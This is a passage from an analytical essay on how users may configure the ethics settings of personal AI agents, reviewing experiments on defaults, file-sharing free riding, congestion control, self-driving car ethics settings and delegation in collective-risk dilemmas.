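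The model assumes that users can see the average. Experimenters announce it after each round, but no company publishes the share of agents that mention worn clutches, so users have to guess. If their guesses don't fall along with the average, a decline can't cause further decline. If everyone went on believing that the average was 0.70, it would fall to 0.48 and stay there. But if everyone went on believing that it was 0.1, it would end up at 0.15, lower than it would be if they had accurate information.

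It also assumes that people reconsider at random, although those with the most to gain are more likely to look for the setting. If all the free riders are among the half who revise, a prosocial default leads to about 0.63 instead of 0.75. Finally, it assumes that the company leaves the default alone, but a developer under pressure from competitors could change the setting for every user who keeps the default, all at once.

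### When people choose their own default

Inertia is hard to study in a laboratory because participants are already at a screen, waiting for the next round. Diederich, Goeschl and Waichman (2023), in *Self-nudging is more ethical, but less efficient than social nudging*, avoided this problem by running a public goods game online over ten days, with 1,080 people from the general population in Germany in fixed groups of four. Each person received 80 units a day, and each unit contributed returned 0.4 units to every member of the group. Participants received a link by email every morning. To make taking part a small nuisance, the researchers had them type in a user name and password that their browser could not save. Anyone who didn't log in that day contributed their default.

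In some groups the default was to give nothing, and in others it was to give everything. In the rest, each participant chose a default after the first round and could not change it later. The researchers also varied what people learned about their group. In the case they treat as standard, members saw the others' average contribution but not their defaults.

The self-chosen defaults in that case averaged 44% of the daily endowment. About a third of people chose exactly half, about 7% chose zero, and another 7% chose everything. Across the four versions of the experiment, between 62% and 72% picked exactly what they had just given by hand, and most of the others picked less. People asked to set up an agent on its first day might likewise record how they feel at the start, which is when people are most generous in most public goods games.

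The default of giving everything raised total giving about 30% above the level under the zero default, averaged over the ten days. Giving fell from 52% of the endowment on the first day to 37% on the last under the zero default, but rose from 45% to 50% under the default of giving everything. Self-chosen defaults were much more generous than the zero default but did not raise total giving above that level. On days when they logged in, people who had chosen their own default gave a little less than active players under the zero default. This difference was not statistically significant, but it was enough to cancel out what the self-chosen defaults added on other days.

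Most of the benefit of the full default came from people who failed to log in. On an average day they were between 11% and 15% of players, and they gave 80 units under the full default and none under the zero default. The revision model also predicts that active players give more under the full default because they match what the absent ones give. The evidence for this is thin. In the standard case, active players cut their giving by about one unit a day under the zero default and showed no clear decline under the full one, as the model predicts. But when Diederich and colleagues combined all four versions, active players' giving declined under both defaults, and the difference between the declines was only marginally significant.

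The daily login also makes this default stickier than an AI setting would be, because participants who wanted to depart from it had to make the effort again every day. A user has to change an agent's setting only once, and might do so after a single bad experience with a buyer. Inertia then keeps the new setting in place.

The experiment also tests letting users pick their own setting when they set up an agent. In the model, if half the users never revise and their settings average 0.44, the population ends at 0.37, well short of what a fully prosocial default achieves. The German groups did worse than this suggests, because choosing their own defaults gained them nothing over a default of zero. Self-chosen defaults did better when groups could see each other's average default. The published version of the study, *Trading off autonomy and efficiency in choice architectures* (Diederich, Goeschl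 and Waichman, 2025), recommends combining self-chosen defaults with this information for policy-makers committed to autonomy.

The researchers object to the full default on ethical grounds. Fewer than one person in ten would have chosen it, so imposing it overrides nearly everyone's preference. This is a fair objection to shipping maximally considerate agents, but it applies equally to shipping selfish ones, because hardly anyone chose zero either.

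### Green electricity

A default can last for years. Liebe, Gewinner and Diekmann (2021), in *Large and persistent effects of green energy defaults*, studied two electricity companies in Switzerland that had made renewable power the standard option for existing customers, who could opt out. Among more than 200,000 households and 8,000 businesses, around 80% of each group stayed with the green option, and the effect was largely stable for at least four years. Where green power costs more, customers who stay with it contribute to a public good, since everyone shares the benefit of lower emissions.

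Slow revision can't easily explain this pattern. If all customers had started on the green default and one in twenty had reconsidered each month, the share in the model would be about 47% after four years and still falling. An early loss followed by years of stability fits better with some people acting quickly and the rest never acting. The model reaches 0.80 if about 57% of people never revise, but that estimate is unreliable. Some of the customers who stayed might have chosen green power without the default. They also probably had little idea how many of their neighbours had opted out, so the feedback that drives unravelling may have been missing.

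The result is more surprising for businesses than for households, because one would expect a firm to look at its bills. How much electricity customers used also had only a weak effect on whether they accepted the default. Heavy users pay the most under any extra charge per unit, so many more of them should have left if customers had been weighing the price. Liebe, Gewinner and Diekmann also looked for moral licensing, where people who have done one good thing feel entitled to be careless about another, and found no sign that customers on green power used disproportionately more electricity.

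### File sharing

Precedents from software are less encouraging. Napster, which popularized file sharing after its release in 1999, saved each download to a folder that other users could copy from, so users shared files by default. They could easily avoid sharing, and often did.

The file-sharing network Gnutella, released in 2000, had no central server and kept no record of who shared files and who downloaded them. In *Free riding on Gnutella*, Adar and Huberman (2000) sampled its traffic for 24 hours and found that almost 70% of users shared no files. The top 1% of computers returned nearly half of all responses to searches. Adar and Huberman warned that such systems might collapse.

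It is hard to establish whether free riding then grew. *Free riding on Gnutella revisited* (2005) updated the figures and found that the network's overall performance was getting worse. Hughes, Walkerdine and Lee report in *Monitoring Challenges and Approaches for P2P File-Sharing Systems* that free riders had gone from 66% of users to 85% in four years, and that the top 1% still served almost half of the files. Hughes had suggested that prosecutions for copyright infringement might be the reason. If so, the increase wasn't unravelling, because people could have stopped sharing because it had become more dangerous, regardless of what other users did.

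But Zhao, Stutzbach and Rejaie (2005), in *Characterizing Files in the Modern Gnutella Network*, reported that free riding had fallen sharply. They asked each computer for its list of shared files, and on one day in June 2005 only 15% of the computers they reached shared nothing, compared with 25% in a 2002 study. They speculated that faster connections had made sharing easier and that the companies behind the software had persuaded users to share.

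The two results are almost impossible to reconcile. The crawl by Zhao and colleagues reached fewer than a fifth of the 2.2 million computers on the network, and many of the others were behind firewalls. If every computer they missed had shared nothing, free riders would have made up about 84% of the total, so the 85% figure requires practically all of the unreached users to be free riders. The network may have changed between the two measurements, or the methods may have counted different things. Either way, Gnutella is poor evidence for a steady decline, although it shows that sharing can be rare within months of a system's release.

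Gnutella didn't collapse in those years, either. The number of people using it at once had tripled in the year before the June 2005 crawl, to around 2 million. Copying a file doesn't use it up, so a few generous people can keep files available for everyone else. But a clinic slot held for one patient is unavailable to others, so a patient whose agent holds only one slot can't make up for a hundred agents that each hold four.

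### Reciprocity that a better program could exploit

BitTorrent was designed to reward users for sharing. It splits a file into small blocks, which the people downloading it trade with one another through a program called a client. Every ten seconds, each user's client ranks its trading partners by how fast they have been sending data, then sends data to the fastest few. It also sends some to a few partners at random, which gets newcomers started and may find faster partners. Anyone who sends nothing should therefore download slowly.

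How much a BitTorrent user received depended only loosely on how much they gave. In *Do incentives build robustness in BitTorrent?*, Piatek, Isdal and colleagues estimated that a client sending 100 kilobytes a second to a partner could cut this to 15 with only a 1% lower chance of getting data in return. Every user was giving more than they needed to. The researchers wrote a client called BitTyrant to find and exploit this surplus. It ranks partners by how much they send for each unit they receive. It sends 10% less to a partner that has reciprocated for three rounds in a row, and 20% more to one that stops reciprocating.

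In a test on 114 real downloads, BitTyrant was about 70% faster at the median than Azureus, then the most popular client, and a quarter of its downloads finished in half the time or less. A user gained from BitTyrant whether or not other people used it, while people with ordinary clients could get slower downloads. These payoffs look a lot like those of a user whose agent presses every advantage.

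BitTyrant let users choose whether to contribute the capacity it saved. In *Building BitTyrant, a (more) strategic BitTorrent client*, Piatek, Isdal and colleagues (2007) concluded that if everyone used such a client, overall performance would improve if users kept contributing the surplus and worsen if they withheld it.

Locher, Moore and colleagues went further in *Free Riding in BitTorrent is Cheap*, building a client called BitThief that downloaded entire files without uploading any real data. Attempts to strengthen the rewards for uploading had mixed results. In simulations for *Building Better Incentives for Robustness in BitTorrent* (2011), users who already had the complete file favoured people who had contributed, but BitTyrant users still did as well as the rewarded contributors and significantly slowed ordinary users.

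BitTorrent kept working after BitTyrant's release. By August 2007 people had downloaded BitTyrant hundreds of thousands of times, but millions used BitTorrent every day, and not everyone who downloads a program keeps using it. Although BitTyrant was free and much faster, most users had evidently not switched to it in its first months. Most people seem to have kept their client's default behaviour. When Piatek and colleagues surveyed about 300,000 internet addresses in April 2006, three clients accounted for 82% of use. The developers of those three programs could have done more to change how BitTorrent users treated each other than individual users could by adjusting their own settings.

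### Congestion control

The longest-lived example is internet congestion control. When several computers send data through the same link, each gains by sending faster, but all of them suffer if none slows down. This happened in October 1986 between the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the nearby university campus, where the data rate dropped from 32,000 bits a second to 40. The computer scientist Van Jacobson worked out a remedy for TCP, the set of rules that governs most internet connections. The sender speeds up gradually while data is getting through and slows down sharply, traditionally by half, when some goes missing, because missing data usually means that a link is full.

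Slowing down when data goes missing is a prosocial setting, because a computer that ignored the missing data would often get a larger share of the link at its neighbours' expense. The owners of many computers can change the method with a command or two, but hardly any of them do. Versions of Jacobson's remedy have been in general use for more than three decades, although by the logic of the public goods game they should have disappeared long ago.

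It probably helps that the benefit of cheating is hard to notice. A household whose video stutters will blame the provider or the router and might buy a faster connection, but it won't think of making its computer yield less to other traffic.

The people who do revise these settings work for companies that write operating systems and browsers or run large websites, and some of their revisions have been less considerate of other users. Browser makers raised the number of connections a browser opens to one site from two to about six. Each connection still follows the rule, but together they take a larger share of a crowded link. In 2016 Google published a method called BBR, which doesn't treat every lost packet as a signal to slow down. On some links its first version took much more than an equal share from connections using older methods, and Google later reworked it to coexist with them better.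 Most users didn't know about these changes. With a period of one year, the rate at which users revise the settings themselves is close to zero, yet the behaviour of their connections has changed several times.

### Who goes looking for the setting

Green tariffs and congestion control survived where people gained little by leaving them, or couldn't tell what they would gain. File sharers, by contrast, could see from a progress bar when a download was slow, and some also had lawsuits to worry about. Reciprocity in BitTorrent didn't remove the temptation to share less, but people who did so needed a more sophisticated client to still get good service.

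How easy a setting is to change also matters, and other people can make it easier. A research team had to work out how to exploit BitTorrent's surplus, but afterwards anyone could do it with one download. An instruction that makes an agent bargain harder would spread even more easily, because once one inventive user has written it, everyone else can paste it in.

Personal agents probably have settings of both kinds. The number of clinic slots an agent holds while its user decides is much like congestion control. The user sees only that the agent has booked an appointment, and may never learn that the setting exists. For settings like this, the developer's default will matter far more than the mix of free riders and conditional cooperators among its customers.

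Selling a car is closer to downloading a film. The seller sees the price, cares about it, and is already giving the agent instructions, so asking it not to mention a faulty clutch takes only one more sentence. A revision rate of 5% a month makes little sense here, because people think about the setting whenever they have something to sell. Each sale is much like another round in the laboratory, except that the seller is unlikely to know what other sellers have told their agents.

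## What do people choose when they set the ethics of a self-driving car?

Philosophers first developed the worry about letting users choose a machine's ethics by considering self-driving cars. In the standard example, a car enters a tunnel with five people in its path and can either hit them or swerve into the wall and injure its passenger. If the owner can choose the car's response in advance, the prosocial setting spares the five people and the selfish setting protects the passenger.

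In 2017 Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued that owners would be better off if they couldn't choose their car's ethics. They compared a personal ethics setting, which each owner picks, with a mandatory one that is the same in every car. With personal settings, some owners would at first accept a risk to themselves to spare a larger number of people. But as Bracanović recounts in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, Gogoll and Müller expect these owners to realise eventually that selfish owners are taking advantage of them, and to switch to selfish settings too. In the end nobody would be willing to make the sacrifice, and more people would die. They therefore want governments to require cars to minimise harm to everyone affected. They doubt that carmakers around the world could agree on such a standard themselves, especially if buyers disliked it.

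A simple case with invented numbers shows the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose every such emergency involves one passenger and five pedestrians, whoever the car endangers dies, and everybody is equally likely to be any of the six. A person's own setting matters only when they are the passenger, one time in six. Other people's settings matter the other five times. The person's chance of surviving an emergency is then:

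| | Other cars spare the larger number | Other cars protect their passengers |
|---|---|---|
| **My car spares the larger number** | 5 in 6 | 0 |
| **My car protects me** | 6 in 6 | 1 in 6 |

The selfish setting raises a person's chance of survival by one in six whatever others choose, but if everyone chooses it, each person's chance falls from five in six to one in six. On these assumptions, a mandatory setting helps everyone, including people who would have chosen the selfish one.

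### Are drivers also pedestrians?

The result depends on people being passengers in some emergencies and pedestrians in others. Someone who is the passenger in a share *q* of their emergencies survives with probability 1 − *q* if all cars spare the larger number, and with probability *q* if all cars protect their passengers. The mandatory setting is therefore good for people whose *q* is below one half and bad for people whose *q* is above it. The average *q* is one in six, because there are five pedestrians for each passenger, but a commuter who drives everywhere and rarely crosses a road on foot could be well above one half. This commuter has a conflict of interest with people who walk, rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

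Gogoll and Müller leave open whether the people affected should include pedestrians or only people in vehicles. Counting only people in vehicles would make the parties more alike, though people who ride alone would still be in the smaller group more often. They also consider whether owners might pay companions to ride along for protection, but think this is highly unlikely to matter.

The emergencies are also rare. This doesn't change which setting is better for someone who cares only about safety, because the harms and benefits shrink together and stay in the same order. But it means a weak moral objection to the selfish setting can be enough to keep an owner on a prosocial one. Suppose the selfish setting lowers an owner's lifetime risk of death by one in a million, and the owner would pay $10 for that reduction. If the owner would pay more than $10 to avoid owning a car that would run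 down five people, they will keep the prosocial setting.

Gogoll and Müller's prediction that moral owners will switch to selfish settings also has a problem with rarity. These owners have to notice that others are taking advantage of them, but nobody can see the setting of a passing car, and few crashes would depend on it. News reports might make up for this. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, expect such crashes to be so emotionally striking that they get wide publicity and too much weight in people's decisions. They add that even unlikely events will happen with millions of cars on the road, and that programmers need a rule for them in any case. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, also rejects the argument that the dilemmas are irrelevant because they won't happen.

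The same conflict can arise without a dramatic choice in a tunnel. Bracanović quotes a later example from Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, in which two companies sell cars that each prevent 80% of road deaths. The remaining deaths fall equally on passengers and pedestrians with the first company's cars, but nine in ten fall on pedestrians with the second's. Buyers would flock to the second company. It could get this result by adjusting how its cars brake and how much room they leave for other people, without buyers having to change any settings.

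People may be more generous about everyday risks than about certain death. In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2024) used interactive pictures of traffic situations to ask a representative sample of Germans how a driverless car should manoeuvre. Participants were willing to take on some risk to benefit other road users. Krügel and Uhl suggest that the social dilemma may lessen when only risks are at stake.

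### What people would buy

Bonnefon and colleagues ran six online surveys of 1,928 people in the United States in 2015. In the first, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval depended on how many pedestrians would be saved, and in the second survey only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian.

The third survey asked people to imagine being in the car, in some cases with a relative. On average, they still judged the sacrifice to be moral, but they were reluctant to buy a car that would make it. When they imagined a relative beside them, their median likelihood of buying that car was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that protected its passengers.

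In the fourth survey, 267 people divided 100 points among several algorithms. The algorithm that would kill its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality, 50 for use in other people's cars, and only 33 for use in the participant's own. Bonnefon and colleagues call this "the classic signature of a social dilemma". The gap is smaller than that phrase suggests, since the typical participant still gave a third of the points to an algorithm that might kill them. This looks less like outright free riding than like the behaviour of the Zurich students who gave somewhat less than they expected from others.

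The scenarios may also have made people more selfish by putting them in the passenger's seat. Martin objects in a thesis that participants saw the crash from inside the car and never from the road. Martin, Kusev and van Schaik report in *Autonomous vehicles* that seeing both perspectives changes people's moral judgements and what they would buy. Perspective matters for Gogoll and Müller's argument, which works only for owners who remember that they are sometimes pedestrians.

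In *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues (2022) asked 186 people in the UK and 346 in Japan which program they would want if they bought a driverless car. In the UK, 46% chose to save the most lives, 23% the occupants and 23% the pedestrians. In Japan, 57% chose to save the pedestrians, 25% the most lives and 16% the occupants. Most people in both countries therefore chose something other than the selfish setting, which saves the occupants.

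These preferences changed readily when participants imagined a young relative in the scenario. If the relative would often ride in the car, the share who wanted to save the occupants rose to 57% in the UK and 40% in Japan. If the relative would often be a pedestrian, 50% in the UK and 74% in Japan wanted to save pedestrians. An owner might therefore change the setting when a child is born or starts walking to school, whatever other owners do.

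Takaguchi and colleagues also had participants choose between pairs of cars with different programs and prices. On average, British participants would have needed a discount of about £3,170 to choose a car that saved its occupants instead of one that saved the most lives, and Japanese participants would have needed about £6,470. This is the opposite of what self-interest predicts, though 65 of the British participants and 105 of the Japanese preferred the car that saved its occupants.

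Surveys in China found more selfish buyers. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* describes one study in which people were more willing to use and pay extra for cars that protected their passengers. Sui (2023), in *Exploring moral algorithm preferences in autonomous vehicle dilemmas*, surveyed 460 people and found a significant gap between how they would design a car and which car they would buy. The share of owners who would start with a prosocial setting evidently depends on the country and the wording of the question, and none of these surveys can show whether those owners would keep that setting.

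### Programming a car alongside three other owners

Gogoll and Müller predict how owners will respond to each other. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2021) ran the closest test in *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, where people programmed a car at the same time as three other owners. They ran four experiments online, with American participants who had to pass a quiz on the instructions.

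In the basic version, participants programmed their car to hit either a wall, endangering themselves, or five pedestrians. They knew the chance of serious injury or death for each side. They then watched a simulation in which the car entered a tunnel, the pedestrians stepped out and the car followed its programming. Afterwards they learned what the other three owners had chosen, and they could reprogram their car before the next scenario. The other owners were fictitious, and a computer script made their choices after a pause of about 30 seconds, supposedly to let others join. The researchers revealed this only at the end.

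The first three experiments were about risk. When both sides faced the same risk, the 94 participants spared the pedestrians less often as that risk rose from 10% to 90%. When the risks varied separately, 276 new participants spared the pedestrians more often if the driver's risk was low or the pedestrians' risk was high. In the third experiment, 111 people could use a slider to set how high the pedestrians' risk had to be before the car would swerve. They set higher thresholds when the driver was in more danger, but the average threshold was always below the driver's own risk. According to the Army Research Laboratory's *Army researchers expand study of ethics, artificial intelligence* (2021), most participants were willing to endanger the driver even if the pedestrians were in less danger.

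The fourth experiment, with 200 new participants, varied what the other owners did. Each participant made three decisions, always with a 90% risk to themselves. Before each decision, they read how many people in "previous studies" had chosen the wall. One group read high figures and then saw the scripted owners mostly choose the wall. The other group read low figures and saw them mostly choose the pedestrians.

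| Risk to pedestrians | Prosocial owners: figure announced | Prosocial owners: chose the wall | Selfish owners: figure announced | Selfish owners: chose the wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | 2 of 3 | 5% | 0 of 3 |
| 50% | 70% | 3 of 3 | 20% | 0 of 3 |
| 90% | 85% | 3 of 3 | 35% | 1 of 3 |

Participants spared the pedestrians more often when the other owners did. Those matched with selfish owners still often spared the pedestrians, and de Melo and colleagues conclude that people do not converge on self-protection, contrary to Gogoll and Müller's prediction.

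The other owners had a clear but moderate influence, accounting for about 6% of the variation between participants. Since every decision was either the wall or the pedestrians, an effect of this size means the groups differed by at most about 24 percentage points, assuming they were equally large. The announced figures were 50 points apart, so participants matched at most about half of the difference. This is close to the result from the Zurich students' tables, where giving rose by 0.425 tokens for each token the others gave.

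With a response this weak, prosocial choices in the decay model fall but level off above zero if some people make them regardless. The experiment is therefore evidence against a complete collapse, but not against a large decline.

The self-driving car experiment was also too short to detect a decline toward self-interest. After three rounds, the Zurich students were still giving about 7 of their 20 tokens, and an observer would not have concluded that cooperation was unravelling. De Melo and colleagues' participants didn't even face the same decision three times, because the risk to pedestrians changed from one scenario to the next.

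The fourth experiment also may not have been a social dilemma for its participants, because they had no payoff table. De Melo and colleagues thought it might be inappropriate to attach money to decisions about human life. They do use a payoff table to illustrate the dilemma. In it, four owners who all spare the pedestrians get 16 points each, and four who all hit them get 8 each. An owner who alone spares them gets 4 points, while the others get 12 each. This is the public goods game with 8 tokens each and a pot that doubles. The team had earlier studied a similar game in which cars put nobody in danger.

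Without those payoffs, participants lost nothing when the other owners chose selfishly, because the pedestrians were simulated strangers and never the participants themselves. Someone who kept choosing the wall might have felt foolish or out of step, but nobody was exploiting them. The experiment is therefore a better test of conformity than of the resentment that Gogoll and Müller describe. Participants were also probably more generous than real owners would be, since choosing the wall led only to an animated crash.

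The announcement may have mattered more than the other owners' choices. De Melo and colleagues varied how others behaved in their second experiment and found no significant effect. Their fourth experiment, designed to study the question better, included the announced figures. If those figures caused the different result, a carmaker that published how many customers had chosen each setting could influence other customers in either direction. De Melo and colleagues suggest that media campaigns about social norms could influence such decisions.

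Sparing the pedestrians didn't always minimise harm. When each of five pedestrians faced a 10% risk of injury, driving on would injure 0.5 people on average, while swerving would injure 0.9. A participant who drove on in that scenario might have been acting selfishly or trying to minimise injuries.

### A mandatory setting, or none

Bonnefon and colleagues found that people generally did not welcome regulation, even though it could get everyone out of the social dilemma. In their fifth survey, average support for legally enforcing the sacrifice was below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario, even when it would save ten lives. In the sixth, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 out of 100 without such regulation and 21 with it. They caution that these answers reflect early public feeling about a new issue and may not last.

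If a mandatory setting deters people from buying driverless cars, it could cause more deaths than it prevents. Takaguchi and colleagues call this the utility paradox. Before they described the possible crash settings, 74% of their British participants and 82% of the Japanese said they were likely to buy a driverless car. Under the most popular mandatory setting, this fell to 47% in the UK and 60% in Japan. Part of the drop may be because participants had by then learned that a car might have to choose between saving its occupants and saving pedestrians. When they answered the first question, they had read only that the cars would need programming for collisions. The share who would buy under at least one of the three possible rules, about 77% in the UK and 79% in Japan, is a better guide to what a choice of settings could achieve.

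The difference would still be very large if people acted on it. Suppose driverless cars prevent 90% of road deaths and everyone who doesn't buy one goes on driving. Of every 100 road deaths in the UK today, about 31 would remain if 77% of people switched. If only 47% switched, human drivers alone would account for 53, which is more than 31 whatever crash rule the driverless cars followed. But hypothetical purchases are weak evidence of what people would do, and many passengers will never buy a driverless car. *Goodness behind a wheel* notes that driverless cars already operate in some American cities. Someone who hails one as a taxi can leave its crash settings to the company that owns it.

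Bracanović rejects both personal and mandatory ethics settings, arguing that personal settings would mostly be selfish and would use other people merely as a means to the owner's survival. A mandatory setting would take a moral decision away from individuals and let the state use them as a means. Bracanović compares this to killing a healthy hospital visitor and giving the organs to five dying patients. Most utilitarians reject that too, because people would live in fear if they knew it could happen to them. A mandatory setting would spread that fear more widely, since far more people use roads every day than visit hospitals for tests. Bracanović proposes a car with no rule for choosing one life over another, even though the mandatory setting would save more lives.

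The fear is speculative, as Bracanović partly concedes, since a mandatory setting might also reassure people by making roads safer. The claim that personal settings would mostly be selfish fits the American purchase surveys better than the British and Japanese ones. But a car without ethics settings might be popular. According to *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, participants in one study preferred a car that stays in its lane and makes an emergency stop, whether or not that produces the best outcome.

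But such a car still distributes risk, and Krügel and Uhl argue that "hitting the brakes" doesn't avoid the ethical question. If the car in the tunnel brakes too late and stays in its lane, it hits the five pedestrians. Its passenger is then as well protected as under the selfish setting.

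## How do people set AI agents that act for them, and how do they revise the settings?

Participants in the tunnel experiment lost nothing when the other car owners chose selfishly, so the experiment can't show how people set a machine when other people's settings affect them. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch had already studied that question in 2019, in five experiments where 1,225 volunteers decided only whether to run the car's air conditioning.

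The first experiment had 96 American participants, each playing with three other people, according to Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?* When the car stopped, a participant could turn the air conditioning on for comfort or leave it off to save energy. Half decided on the spot, and the other half programmed the car in advance. Over ten repetitions, those who programmed the car left the air conditioning off significantly more often. This held for people who rated themselves as selfish and for those who rated themselves as generous.

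The team had expected the opposite, because research on human intermediaries suggested that AI representatives would make people care less about others, as Gratch explained in USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019). The researchers concluded that programming makes selfish short-term rewards less salient. For example, someone writing instructions for a car is less preoccupied with the heat than someone sitting in it, and so can think more about other people. The same effect appeared in the last experiment, which used an abstract game without cars.

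In one experiment, participants could reprogram their cars during the game and still cooperated more than people who decided on the spot. In another, participants adjusted their programs to their counterparts' behavior, as Carne reports in *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition*. Pacific Standard reports that the benefit of programming didn't depend on whether the others were cooperative or competitive. Both can be true if selfish counterparts reduce cooperation about equally in people who program and people who decide on the spot. Programming would then raise the initial level of cooperation without making it any less likely to break down.

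The machine itself may have little to do with the effect. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2018), in *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented by autonomous agents*, found that people were also fairer when they programmed an agent to bargain for them. One of their tests was the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and both get nothing if the other refuses. The researchers compared programming with the strategy method, in which people state in advance what they would do in every possible situation, as the Zurich students did in their contribution tables. People who have to consider all the cases together may look for one consistent rule, and fairness is an obvious candidate.

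Planning ahead doesn't always make people fairer. De Melo and colleagues cite an experiment by Grosz and others in which people were more demanding when they negotiated through an agent than in person. In another, by Elmalech, Sarne and Agmon, people wrote programs that played closer to the self-interested strategies of game theory than they did themselves. Brandts and Charness found that the strategy method made no difference in the prisoner's dilemma or chicken.

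### The collective-risk dilemma

Much of the later work uses a game called the collective-risk dilemma, in which a group has to raise a target sum or risk losing its money. In the version used in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022), six players each start with 40 units and pay 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared account in each of ten rounds. If the account holds at least 120 units at the end, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, there is a 90% chance that they all lose it.

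A fair share is 20 units, or 2 per round. If everyone pays that, each player keeps 20 for certain. If nobody pays anything, each has a one-in-ten chance of keeping 40, which is worth 4 on average. Each player is tempted to let the others pay, because if five players give 24 each, the sixth can give nothing and keep all 40.

In this game, a payment can be in the payer's own interest, whereas in the public goods game each token costs the giver the same amount whatever the others do. If the other five players pay in 100 between them, someone who adds the missing 20 keeps 20 for certain instead of an average of 4. If the others pay only 70, even a player's full 40 would miss the target and be wasted. The game is therefore closer to the market in which agents show each other identity cards than to the clinic queue, where leaving a slot free is never in one's own interest.

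Fernández Domingos and colleagues had some groups play a game themselves and others delegate to software agents. In one version, participants picked one of five ready-made agents. In another, they customised an agent by setting a threshold and choosing how much it would contribute when the others' last contributions were above, below or equal to that threshold. Nobody could change their agent once the game started.

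Eight of the 12 human groups reached the target, compared with 13 of the 15 groups that picked agents and seven of the eight that customised them. This is encouraging, but the samples are small. If delegation made no difference and the seven failures were spread at random over the 35 groups, at least four would fall among the 12 human groups about one time in six.

Of the 48 participants who customised an agent, 31% had it pay 2 units every round and 8% had it pay nothing. Only 10% chose a reciprocal agent, which pays more when others pay more. The largest group, 41%, chose a compensating agent, which pays when the others haven't paid enough.

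Compensators do the opposite of conditional cooperators, and they would slow the decay of a public good. Suppose that in the earlier decay model a share *k* of people give exactly the fraction that the last average fell short of full contributions. The next average is then

*A*′ = *u* + *c*λ*A* + *k*(1 − *A*).

With *u* = 0.1 and λ = 0.9 as before, splitting the conditional cooperators into 0.3 who match and 0.3 who compensate raises the end point from 0.22 to about 0.39. But people in this game have a reason to compensate, because their payment might save the group's money. People in the clinic queue have no such reason, so compensators are probably rare among the users of personal agents, except in small groups with a common target, such as the flats in a building that share a battery.

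Fernández Domingos and colleagues think delegation helped because it commits people to a plan. An agent keeps following the plan it was given, while a person playing by hand can plan to pay a fair share and then stop in round four because keeping the money is tempting or because someone else has paid nothing.

### One chance to reprogram

Commitment of this kind lasts only as long as the user can't change the program. *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when the user can. The researchers recruited 460 people online and put them in groups of four. Each person started with 40 units, worth £4, and each group had ten rounds to raise 80 units. After the game, the researchers announced an unexpected second game with the same groups, and people with agents could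 reprogram them before it began.

The risk of losing everything after missing the target was 50% this time, so cooperation no longer earned more on average. If everyone in a group pays 20, each member keeps 20 for certain, and if no one pays, each has a 50% chance of keeping 40, which also averages 20. A group might therefore miss the target because it failed to coordinate or because its members preferred to gamble.

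In 71 groups, participants programmed agents by filling in a table. They chose an opening payment and a response to each possible average payment by the others in the previous round. They also set a switching point, a total in the shared account at which the agent would switch to a second set of responses. In the other 44 groups, participants played the game themselves. In both conditions, some people could pay 0, 2 or 4 units a round and others could pay any whole number from 0 to 4.

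Nearly everyone programmed an agent that could change its behaviour. Only 32 of the 284 people with agents entered the same payment throughout the first set of responses, and only 16 did so in both sets. Most agents still paid about the same amount every round, because the others' payments hardly varied and triggered the same response each time. Someone who saw only the payments could have mistaken many of these conditional programs for unconditional ones.

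With three payment options, the groups with agents paid in an average of 91.8 units in the first game, well over the target, and 79.9 in the second. In both games, they paid significantly more than the groups playing by hand. With five options, payments did not differ significantly between the two kinds of group.

The individual changes suggest that the drop from 91.8 to 79.9 was a correction rather than the start of a decay. Among people with agents, those whose group had failed raised their contributions sharply compared with those whose group had succeeded, who cut theirs. Among people playing by hand, contributions fell on average whether their group had succeeded or not, and groups that had failed contributed less in the second game than groups that had succeeded. That last comparison includes only seven failed groups.

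Some of the correction could also be regression to the mean. Failed groups had by definition paid too little, and successful ones enough, so if people had filled in the table again without much thought, the totals of both would tend to move back towards the average. Groups with agents also seem to have failed more often through near misses than through refusals to pay, so their members had less to forgive.

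Terrucha and colleagues suggest that people with agents may not have retaliated because they read low payments as programming mistakes, or because they cared more about the target than about punishing anyone. It may also have mattered that they made their decisions before play started, when they had nobody to be angry with. The experiment can't separate these explanations, partly because people with agents could see, before the second game, how the others in their group had programmed theirs.

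### Why the agents kept missing

The groups with agents often contributed about enough on average but still missed the target. In the first game, 42 of the 71 groups with agents reached it, compared with 37 of the 44 that played by hand. The gap came from the version with five options, where 91% of the groups playing by hand and only about half of the groups with agents reached the target in both games.

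This can easily happen. Suppose three agents pay 2 units every round, while the fourth pays 1 in the first round and 2 after that. The account ends at 79, one unit short, and everyone then has a 50% chance of losing what they have left. People playing by hand would see 71 in the account before the last round, and one of them could pay 3 instead of 2, but the agents follow their tables and pay 2 each.

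Even a group that learns to aim better can fall short. If its total is as likely to land above its aim as below it, a group that aims for exactly 80 falls short about half the time. Aiming for 90 is safer but wastes money when the extra isn't needed. The groups with three options lowered their average from 91.8 to 79.9, which reduced waste but also removed their safety margin.

For a personal agent, this suggests that a user can intend to be considerate and still choose an inconsiderate setting. The user then has to notice the result to correct the setting. Members of these groups saw a total and a target, but someone selling a car through an agent rarely finds out whether the buyer felt fairly treated.

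Two games also can't show whether cooperation decays over the long run, because they allow only one revision. With groups this varied, a decline as gradual as the one in Zurich would be too small to detect after one revision. Terrucha and colleagues also prompted everyone to reprogram, so their experiment doesn't measure how often users would reconsider a setting on their own.

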